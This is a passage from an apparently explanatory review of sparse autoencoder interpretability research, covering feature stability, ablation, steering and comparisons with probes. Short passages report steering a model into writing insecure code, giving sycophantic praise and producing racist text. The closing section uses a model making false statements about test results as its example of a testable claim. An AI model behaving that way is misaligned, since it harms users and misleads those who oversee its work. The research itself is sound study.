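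In GPT-2 the shared region is large. The unstable features occupy about 59–65% of the layer's 768 dimensions, measured by effective rank, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. Any two regions that large would overlap considerably by chance. Stronger evidence comes from a classifier trained to recognise unstable features from their decoder directions in one run, which worked about as well on another run, with F1 scores of roughly 0.7. If this account is right, researchers could sometimes make reliable claims about a subspace even when claims about its individual features would not hold after retraining.

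#### Crowded features are more stable

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to use a single run to predict which features are stable, which would avoid training dozens of autoencoders to find out. They trained three TopK autoencoders at each of three sparsity levels on Pythia-70M and called a feature stable if the other two runs also found it.

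After a billion training tokens, about 64% of features were stable with $K$ = 64, 56% with $K$ = 128 and only 3.4% with $K$ = 256. Dead and nearly dead features explain part of the drop at $K$ = 256, but even among features active often enough to study, only about 16% were stable.

The best single predictor of a feature's stability was how close its decoder direction was to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. In a random pair of one stable and one unstable feature, the stable one has the closer neighbours about 82% of the time. How often each feature is active identifies the stable one only 61% of the time. Lim and colleagues had expected isolated features to be more stable, because it seems that every run would have to find an isolated direction.

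Matched features were active on the same tokens, with a typical correlation of 0.90, while the second-best match had a correlation of 0.03 or less. This is evidence against the explanation that crowded features match more often simply because they have more directions nearby to match with. Although a cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, it seems to pick out the same feature in these dictionaries.

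### The limits of more data

Longer training increases agreement between seeds, so the remaining disagreement might simply result from stopping training too early. Lim and colleagues' results give this some support. With $K$ = 64, the stable share of the features they could classify rose from 15% after 50 million tokens to 76% after a billion.

Ghosh and colleagues compared dictionaries trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. The table shows their results for Gemma 2 2B. A feature has the *same partner* if the encoder and decoder pairings agree, and it is *shared* if both cosines also exceed 0.7.

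| Training tokens | ReLU, same partner | ReLU, shared | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 76% | 28% | 67% | 2% |
| 25 million | 83% | 41% | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 85% | 47% | 83% | 29% |

By 25 million tokens, reconstruction was already very close to that of the full dictionary, so good reconstruction is a poor sign that training has settled on particular features. Having the same partner is also a weak form of agreement. In one pair with moderate cosines, the first feature was described as responding to medical words and the second to mathematical expressions and code.

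These percentages may be higher than two runs with different seeds would give. In two of the three pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, the matched features have the same index number in both dictionaries. This is very unlikely to happen by chance in dictionaries of this size, which suggests that the two runs started from the same random weights. If so, the study measures the effect of data alone.

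Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the features converge as the data grow, under certain conditions. One is that training finds the best solution. Another is that all the best solutions have the same features, apart from their order. More data can't make the second condition true, because if two different dictionaries have the same loss on unlimited text, the choice between them still depends on something else, such as the random seed.

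### Attempts to fix it

The most direct remedy for disagreement between seeds is to train several autoencoders and keep the features they share. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from independent runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the 16,384 features most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary dictionary. That training also moved some features toward less reproducible directions, which suggests that those directions help reconstruction. Pooling also takes more compute than training a single autoencoder, because it requires several runs.

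Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues proposed *Matryoshka* autoencoders in 2025. These discourage absorption because each of their nested dictionaries has to reconstruct the activations on its own. Ghosh and colleagues trained a version with 16,384 features, in which the dictionaries contain the first 512, 1,536, 3,584, 7,680 and 16,384 features.

Suppose the feature for S-words is among the first 512 and the one for "short" comes later. If the general feature is active on "short", the smallest dictionary reconstructs $s$ and misses only $t$, for a squared error of 1. If the specific feature has absorbed the general one, the smallest dictionary reconstructs nothing, and the error is 2. Absorption still makes the whole dictionary sparser, but it now increases the smallest dictionary's error. This effect depends on the order of the features. If both are among the last 8,704, every nested dictionary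 contains either both or neither, and training favours absorption as much as before.

Zhang and Wang's ranking test can't show whether this works, because it compares only texts on which a feature is active, and absorption leaves a feature inactive on some texts where it should be active.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, instead restrict how a feature's encoder and decoder directions can differ. They noticed that the dot product of the two, $w_i \cdot d_i$, clusters near 1 for many features and near 0 for a substantial number of others, which are mostly uninterpretable. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports two similar clusters for the cosine between the two directions.

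Aligned training forces the dot product to be exactly 1 for every feature. The program trains a free vector $a_i$ and computes the encoder direction from it:

$$w_i = a_i + \frac{1-a_i\cdot d_i}{\lVert d_i\rVert^2}\,d_i .$$

The second term adds just enough of the decoder direction to bring the dot product to 1. The rule makes sense for a feature that is present alone, because if the activation vector is 5 times $d_i$, the reading along $w_i$ is 5. The encoder direction can still tilt away from other features, as (1, −0.75) does in the earlier two-dimensional example, where its dot product with (1, 0) is 1.

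In Brzozowski and Chung's experiments on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, this remedy reduced dead features from about 20% of a 4,096-feature ReLU dictionary to nearly zero and generally improved reconstruction at the same sparsity. Dictionaries from different seeds also became more similar. Brzozowski and Chung measure similarity as the average cosine between each feature and its closest match in the other dictionary, so some of the gain could come from having fewer dead features, which would not be expected to match anything. They are sceptical of another remedy, *archetypal* autoencoders, and attribute its reported stability to a shared starting point.

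Aligned training does not rule out absorption. In the fully absorbed solution for "short", the general feature's two directions have the dot product $(s-t)\cdot s = 1$, and the specific feature's have $t\cdot(s+t) = 1$. Both pairs satisfy the constraint exactly, so two aligned dictionaries could agree on every feature and still have general features that miss the same cases.

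## Whether the model uses the features

A feature can respond to one thing and appear in every training run even if the model never uses it. A sparse autoencoder is trained only on the activation vectors at one layer, not on what later layers do with them. It will therefore learn a feature for anything that helps to rebuild those vectors, including information that nothing later in the model uses. The residual stream probably holds a lot of such information, because layers add to it without erasing what is there. Barez and colleagues similarly warn that researchers must be careful about what they conclude from the presence of information in activations, which probing studies found in many kinds from 2016 to 2019.

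### Why activity isn't enough

Suppose features A and B are always active together, at equal strengths. Each unit of B raises an answer's score by 3, and A has no effect. In ordinary text, the score also rises by 3 for every unit of A, so A looks as important as B, even though removing A would not change the score.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that this problem is general. Suppose a layer computes two numbers, and the second is 0 in every text the researchers have. In one model, the answer's score equals the first number, and in another it equals the first number plus five times the second. The two models give the same output on all of those texts, so no statistic computed from those activations and outputs can tell them apart. Yet moving the activations a distance of 1 along the direction (0.6, 0.8) raises the score by 0.6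 in the first model and by 4.6 in the second.

Real experiments come close to this situation. Guo and colleagues compared prompts with the same task, answer and length, with at most 11 evaluation prompts in each group. The differences between 11 activation vectors span at most ten dimensions. The change made by steering along a feature's direction typically lay almost entirely outside those dimensions.

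In one example, Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 34.9% after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". The researchers used a statistical method to rank the features by how closely they were associated with the model's answers. Removing the top-ranked feature hardly changed the probability, while removing the 23rd raised it to 40.3%, although the first removal changed the activations four times as much. The researchers chose this example after seeing their results, so it shows that a top-ranked feature can affect the answer less than a lower-ranked one, but not how often this happens.

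### Removing a feature

To find out what a feature does, researchers have to change it. If they set feature $i$ to a value $c$ and leave everything else alone, including the reconstruction error, the activation vector becomes

$$x' = x + (c - f_i)\,d_i .$$

Ablation sets $c$ to 0. The rest of the model then runs on $x'$, and any change in the output comes from the missing contribution. Using ablation, Bricken and colleagues found that removing the Arabic-script feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic tokens.

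The features that matter most by this test are often not the most active ones. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", removed each active feature in turn, and measured the effect on the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany". The five features with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which are sensible steps toward the answer. But the Lakers feature ranked only 70th by activation, and the California feature 97th. Three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects.

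Templeton and colleagues also changed the question to ask for the biggest rival of Bryant's team. The Bryant and Lakers features still had large effects, but the California and Los Angeles features no longer did. This comparison is a useful control because features that merely matched the general subject would probably have mattered for both questions. Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked. For some other prompts, the important features represented only the input or the output, with no visible steps in between.

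Ablation takes a separate run of the model for every feature, so researchers often estimate its effect from the *gradient*, which measures how much the output changes for a tiny change in each activation. If $F(x)$ is the output of interest, such as the log-probability of an answer, the estimated effect of removing feature $i$ is

$$-f_i\, d_i^{T}\nabla F(x) .$$

One backward pass gives this estimate, called an *attribution*, for every feature. On the Kobe Bryant prompt, eight of the ten features with the largest attributions were also among the top ten by ablation.

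Guo and colleagues tested attributions more widely, on GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. When removing a feature changed the output, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91–97% of cases. A linear probe, fitted to how the output varied with the feature across prompts, was correct in only 17–35%. A probe's accuracy can fall below 50% because it can also predict no change. These probes read only the last token, so they predict no change when a feature is active only on earlier tokens.

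According to their analysis, the probe and the gradient can differ for three reasons. The output may not change linearly as the feature varies across prompts. Other parts of the activation may vary together with the feature, like A and B above. The model may also be most sensitive to a feature on the prompts where it is active. Suppose a feature has strength 5 on one prompt in ten and 0 on the others, and the output changes by 2 per unit on that prompt and by 0 elsewhere. Removing the feature lowers the output by 10 on that prompt, which averages to 1 across all ten. Multiplying the average strength, 0.5, by the average sensitivity, 0.2, would give only 0.1.

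#### How ablation can mislead

A model can use a feature even if removing that feature alone has no effect. For example, if two Arabic-script features are active and either is enough to raise an Arabic token's score by 5, removing one leaves the score unchanged, but removing both lowers it by 5. Such cases are likely when a dictionary contains split or redundant features.

A large effect can also come from something other than the concept in the feature's label. Suppose a feature's direction is (0.8, 0.6), its strength is 5, and later layers use only the first number. Removing the feature subtracts (4, 3), and the output changes only because of the 4. Removing a feature with a different meaning, the direction (0.8, −0.6) and the same strength would have the same effect. Chanin and colleagues guarded against this in their test on the word "short" by also removing the feature without its first-letter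 component.

Finally, zero may be an abnormal value. If a feature always has a strength between 4 and 6 in computer code, setting it to 0 there gives later layers a vector that no code would produce, and the model may make errors that have little to do with the feature's usual role. Some researchers set the feature to its average instead. That keeps the activation closer to its normal range but changes the test to whether the feature's *variation* matters.

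### Turning a feature up

Steering sets $c$ to a high value, often in text where the feature would be inactive. It tests whether moving the activations along the feature's direction is enough to produce a behavior. Templeton and colleagues did this with many features of Claude 3 Sonnet. The table gives the values they used, as multiples of the highest activation they observed for each feature.

| Feature | Set to | What the model did |
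|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10× | Identified itself as the bridge |
| Transit infrastructure | 5× | Mentioned a bridge when it otherwise wouldn't have |
| Errors in code | 3× | Invented an error message for correct code |
| Errors in code | −5× | Gave the output that code with a typo would have had without the typo |
| Addition | 5× | Treated a function that multiplies as one that adds |
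| Unsafe code | 5× | Wrote code with a buffer overflow, a common security flaw |
| Sycophantic praise | 5× | Called a user who claimed to have invented "Stop and smell the roses" an "unmatched genius" |
| Hatred and slurs | 20× | Alternated between racist text and condemning itself for it |

These results are good evidence that the directions have the expected effects. The researchers had interpreted the features from texts on which they were active, then steered the model on texts where they weren't, so the interpretations could easily have failed. The result for the addition feature is particularly convincing. When asked for the output of a function that multiplies 1 by 2, the steered model answered 3, and only then explained that the function returned a sum. That order would be hard to explain if the feature had only made words like "sum" more likely.

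They are weaker evidence about what the features do in normal use. All the values are far outside the range the researchers observed, and the −5× setting is impossible in ordinary use because a ReLU never gives a feature a negative activation. Large pushes can also make the rest of the activation vector small by comparison. Suppose an activation vector has length 20 and a push at right angles to it has length 80. The combined vector has length 82, and when the next layer rescales it to 20, the original content shrinks to about a quarter of its size. A model in that state might talk about the bridge because little else is left in its activations.

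Successful steering also doesn't show that the direction corresponds to a single variable in the model. The French-medicine direction from the earlier example would pass a steering test too. And a behavior can have several causes, so producing it with one feature doesn't show that this feature normally produces it.

This matters most for abstract abilities. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) reports a small experiment with three features of Gemma 3 12B that seemed related to reasoning. The table shows the model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Without steering, the model scored 26.7% on AIME and 37.9% on GPQA.

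| Steered feature | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

None of the features improved either score. They may still be involved in reasoning, because pushing a feature too strongly could damage an ability the model already uses well. Even an improvement would have been weak evidence that they are involved. According to the study, simple changes to the wording can raise scores on these benchmarks without engaging any mechanism for reasoning, so a feature that merely encouraged certain words might do the same.

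### Reading a feature's role from the weights

Another approach is to calculate what a feature is connected to, without running any text. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, multiply a feature's directions by the model's own weight matrices. The encoder direction $w_i$ and the embedding $e_t$, the vector with which the model first represents token $t$, give an input score. The decoder direction $d_i$ and the token's output vector $u_t$ give an output score:

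$$\text{input score} = w_i^{T} e_t, \qquad \text{output score} = u_t^{T} d_i .$$

A high input score means that the token itself tends to activate the feature, and a high output score means that the feature makes the token more likely to come next. (The actual calculation also rescales $d_i$ the way the model's last step would.)

One feature of Gemma 2 9B has high output scores for "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled". Liu and Deng counted a feature's tokens as a coherent group if the ten highest-scoring tokens were similar in spelling and in their embeddings, and if the scores were concentrated on a few tokens. They set each cut-off at the median for a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Averaged over layers, 24.0% of features in Gemma 2 2B met this standard, compared with 25.6% in Gemma 2 9B and 20.8% in Llama 3.1 8B.

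The percentages depend heavily on the cut-offs. About half of the Gemma features pass with looser cut-offs, at the 25th percentile, and about 10% pass with stricter ones, at the 75th. The differences between layers are more robust. In Llama, many features in the early layers have coherent input tokens, but hardly any have coherent output tokens. In the last layer, more than half have coherent output tokens, so the early features seem to recognise words and the late ones to predict them.

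#### Features that direct attention

Features without a coherent group of tokens may still have a job. Liu and Deng also calculated how each feature would affect the next layer's attention heads. A head compares a *query* from one token with a *key* from another. If feature $i$ contributes to the query and feature $j$ to the key, their part of the comparison is

$$\frac{(W_Q d_i)\cdot(W_K d_j)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}},$$

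where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's weight matrices and $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of its queries and keys.

Liu and Deng called a feature a query specialist if, in at least one head, it would direct more than 95% of its attention to ten other features. About 54% of features in Gemma 2 9B met this condition, but only 10% in Llama. These are rough estimates of specialisation, because the calculation divides attention among all the features in the dictionary, and only a small fraction would be active on any real text. Still, when they removed query specialists in real text, the predicted head's attention typically changed at least 43 times as much as when they removed other features. A description like "active in legal text" would give no information about this role.

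#### Do the weights agree with the descriptions?

Liu and Deng tested the output scores by ablation too. They took features with coherent output tokens and ran the model on the text that activated each one most. In 88–100% of pairs, removing the feature changed the score of its top token more than removing a comparison feature did. The median change ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 across layers, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison features.

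This confirms that the calculation predicts real effects, but the comparison exaggerates the difference between the paired features. Both features in a pair were active on the same token and had decoder directions of similar length. But ablation removes the direction *multiplied by the activation*, and only the first feature was at its highest recorded activation. The researchers also measured the change on the first feature's top token, which there was no particular reason to expect the other feature to affect.

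A language model read lists of output or input tokens and judged whether each list had one coherent meaning. Its judgments agreed with the classification about 91% of the time, a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.83. The test left out borderline cases, using only features that passed all three criteria or failed all three. It also checked only whether a token list was coherent, not whether it matched a description based on the feature's active examples.

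The most direct measure of such a match is still the earlier test by Bricken and colleagues, in which Claude used explanations of a one-layer model's features to judge which next tokens those features make more likely. The match could be worse in the early layers of larger models, where a feature's effect on the output depends on how the later layers process it.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

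If features are the units a model uses, they should be useful for controlling the model and for detecting what it represents. In 2025, several studies compared features with simpler tools for both purposes, and the results were discouraging.

Wu, Arora and colleagues built AxBench, a benchmark for making a model include a given concept, such as baseball, in its answers. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

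$$\frac{3}{1/a + 1/b + 1/c} ,$$

which punishes a low score on any of them. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while 2, 2 and 0 give 0. A model that talks only about the Golden Gate Bridge, whatever the question, would therefore do badly. Simply telling the model to include the concept worked best, and even simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders. The autoencoders were also uncompetitive at detecting concepts, for which the difference between average activations was among the best methods.

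Kantamneni and colleagues tested detection in difficult conditions, such as few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels or a change in the type of text. They expected a dictionary of meaningful features to help most in these conditions. Classifiers based on features did better than ordinary methods on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods gave no consistent improvement. Google DeepMind's interpretability team got a similar result when it tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests. Linear probes on the activations did better than probes on the learned features, especially on unfamiliar data. As a result, the team lowered the priority of research on sparse autoencoders, although it released the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries later that year.

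These results are strong evidence against using a dictionary when a labelled dataset or a prompt would do. They are less direct evidence about whether the model uses the features. A probe takes in the whole activation vector, including what the dictionary fails to reconstruct, and learns from labels which combination of its values to use. It could therefore outperform the dictionary even if the model used every learned feature in its computation. Probes also have the weakness described at the start of this section, since they can detect information that the model never uses.

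### Replies from supporters of sparse autoencoders

One reply is that the comparisons used the wrong features. Researchers usually choose a feature by the text that activates it, but a feature that recognises baseball in the input may do little to make the model write about baseball. In 2025, Arad and colleagues proposed an *output score*, which measures how well a feature promotes the tokens associated with its decoder direction. They found that steering worked much better when they excluded features with low scores.

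Guo and colleagues provide further support for choosing features by their effects. Among features that a statistical method had already selected, attribution identified the one with the largest steering effect more often than the method's own ranking did. Sets of features chosen by attribution also had larger average ablation effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation or by a probe. This is partly expected, because attribution estimates the effect that these tests measure. The results show that the estimate carries over to new prompts, but not that the features have a single meaning.

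Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tried to give sparse autoencoders a fairer test on AxBench. They matched features of Gemma 2 9B to the tags that users had given their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A feature would match "baseball" if it was active on a large enough share of the tokens in posts with that tag but not in other posts. They then dropped features with low output scores and kept the 50 best matches. They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature, whereas AxBench had used one strength for all features.

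With these changes, the features worked almost as well as LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning a model by training a small number of extra weights. They still didn't quite match prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen consider the comparison with prompting somewhat unfair, because the model was trained specifically to follow instructions. That is true, but someone who only wants a certain output has no reason to avoid prompting, which is the easiest method.

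The improvement shows that poor labels and settings accounted for much of the earlier failure. However, the new procedure starts from a large set of tags and keeps only those for which the dictionary has a good feature. Someone who needs to steer one particular concept may find that the dictionary has no suitable feature for it. The procedure also needs labelled posts, so it loses one of the main advantages of training an autoencoder without labels.

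Another reply is to accept the negative results but argue that they tested the wrong use. *Position* (2025) recommends sparse autoencoders for discovering unknown concepts, not for acting on known ones. All the comparisons above begin with a concept that somebody has named, which is when labels and prompts are available. The study of line lengths in Claude 3.5 Haiku is a good example of discovering something unknown, because features showed researchers where to look after probes had not. On this view, discovering a feature starts an investigation, and the feature needn't be the best detector or steering tool for the concept it reveals.

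### What a causal claim has to specify

Researchers often describe all this evidence in the same words, such as "the refusal feature". Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that an interpretability claim should specify the exact quantity it is about, the intervention that would measure that quantity, and the alternative explanations the evidence can't rule out. They distinguish three questions that need different evidence.

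If a model's activations at some layer predict which requests it will refuse, then one can *detect* refusal at that layer. This doesn't show that the layer contributes to refusing, because an earlier layer could have produced both the refusal and the activations. If changing the activations makes the model refuse more often, the layer can *influence* refusal, at least for that change and on the prompts tested. There may still be other mechanisms for refusal, and the change may not work against new ways of tricking the model. An average effect over many prompts also doesn't show which change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that tricked it.

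A dictionary shows that a sparse set of directions can approximately rebuild the activations, and a good automated explanation predicts when a feature is active, but neither establishes that the feature has a causal role. Ablating a feature does establish a causal effect, but only for that intervention on the prompts tested. Joshi and colleagues cite directions that were accurate as probes but unreliable for steering, and ablations that worked on the test prompts but not on a different kind of text.

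Even a successful intervention may leave several explanations open. If every positive text in an experiment is about holidays and every negative one is about illness, the results can't show whether a direction represents sentiment or subject. Telling the two apart requires texts that break this pattern, such as positive texts about illness.

"This feature makes the model deceptive" is too vague to test. A testable version might be that setting the feature to zero on every token, while keeping the reconstruction error, reduces false statements about test results from 30% to 10% in a specified set of coding tasks. Another researcher could repeat that experiment, compare the effect with that of removing other features of similar strength, and test whether it also occurs in conversations about medicine.
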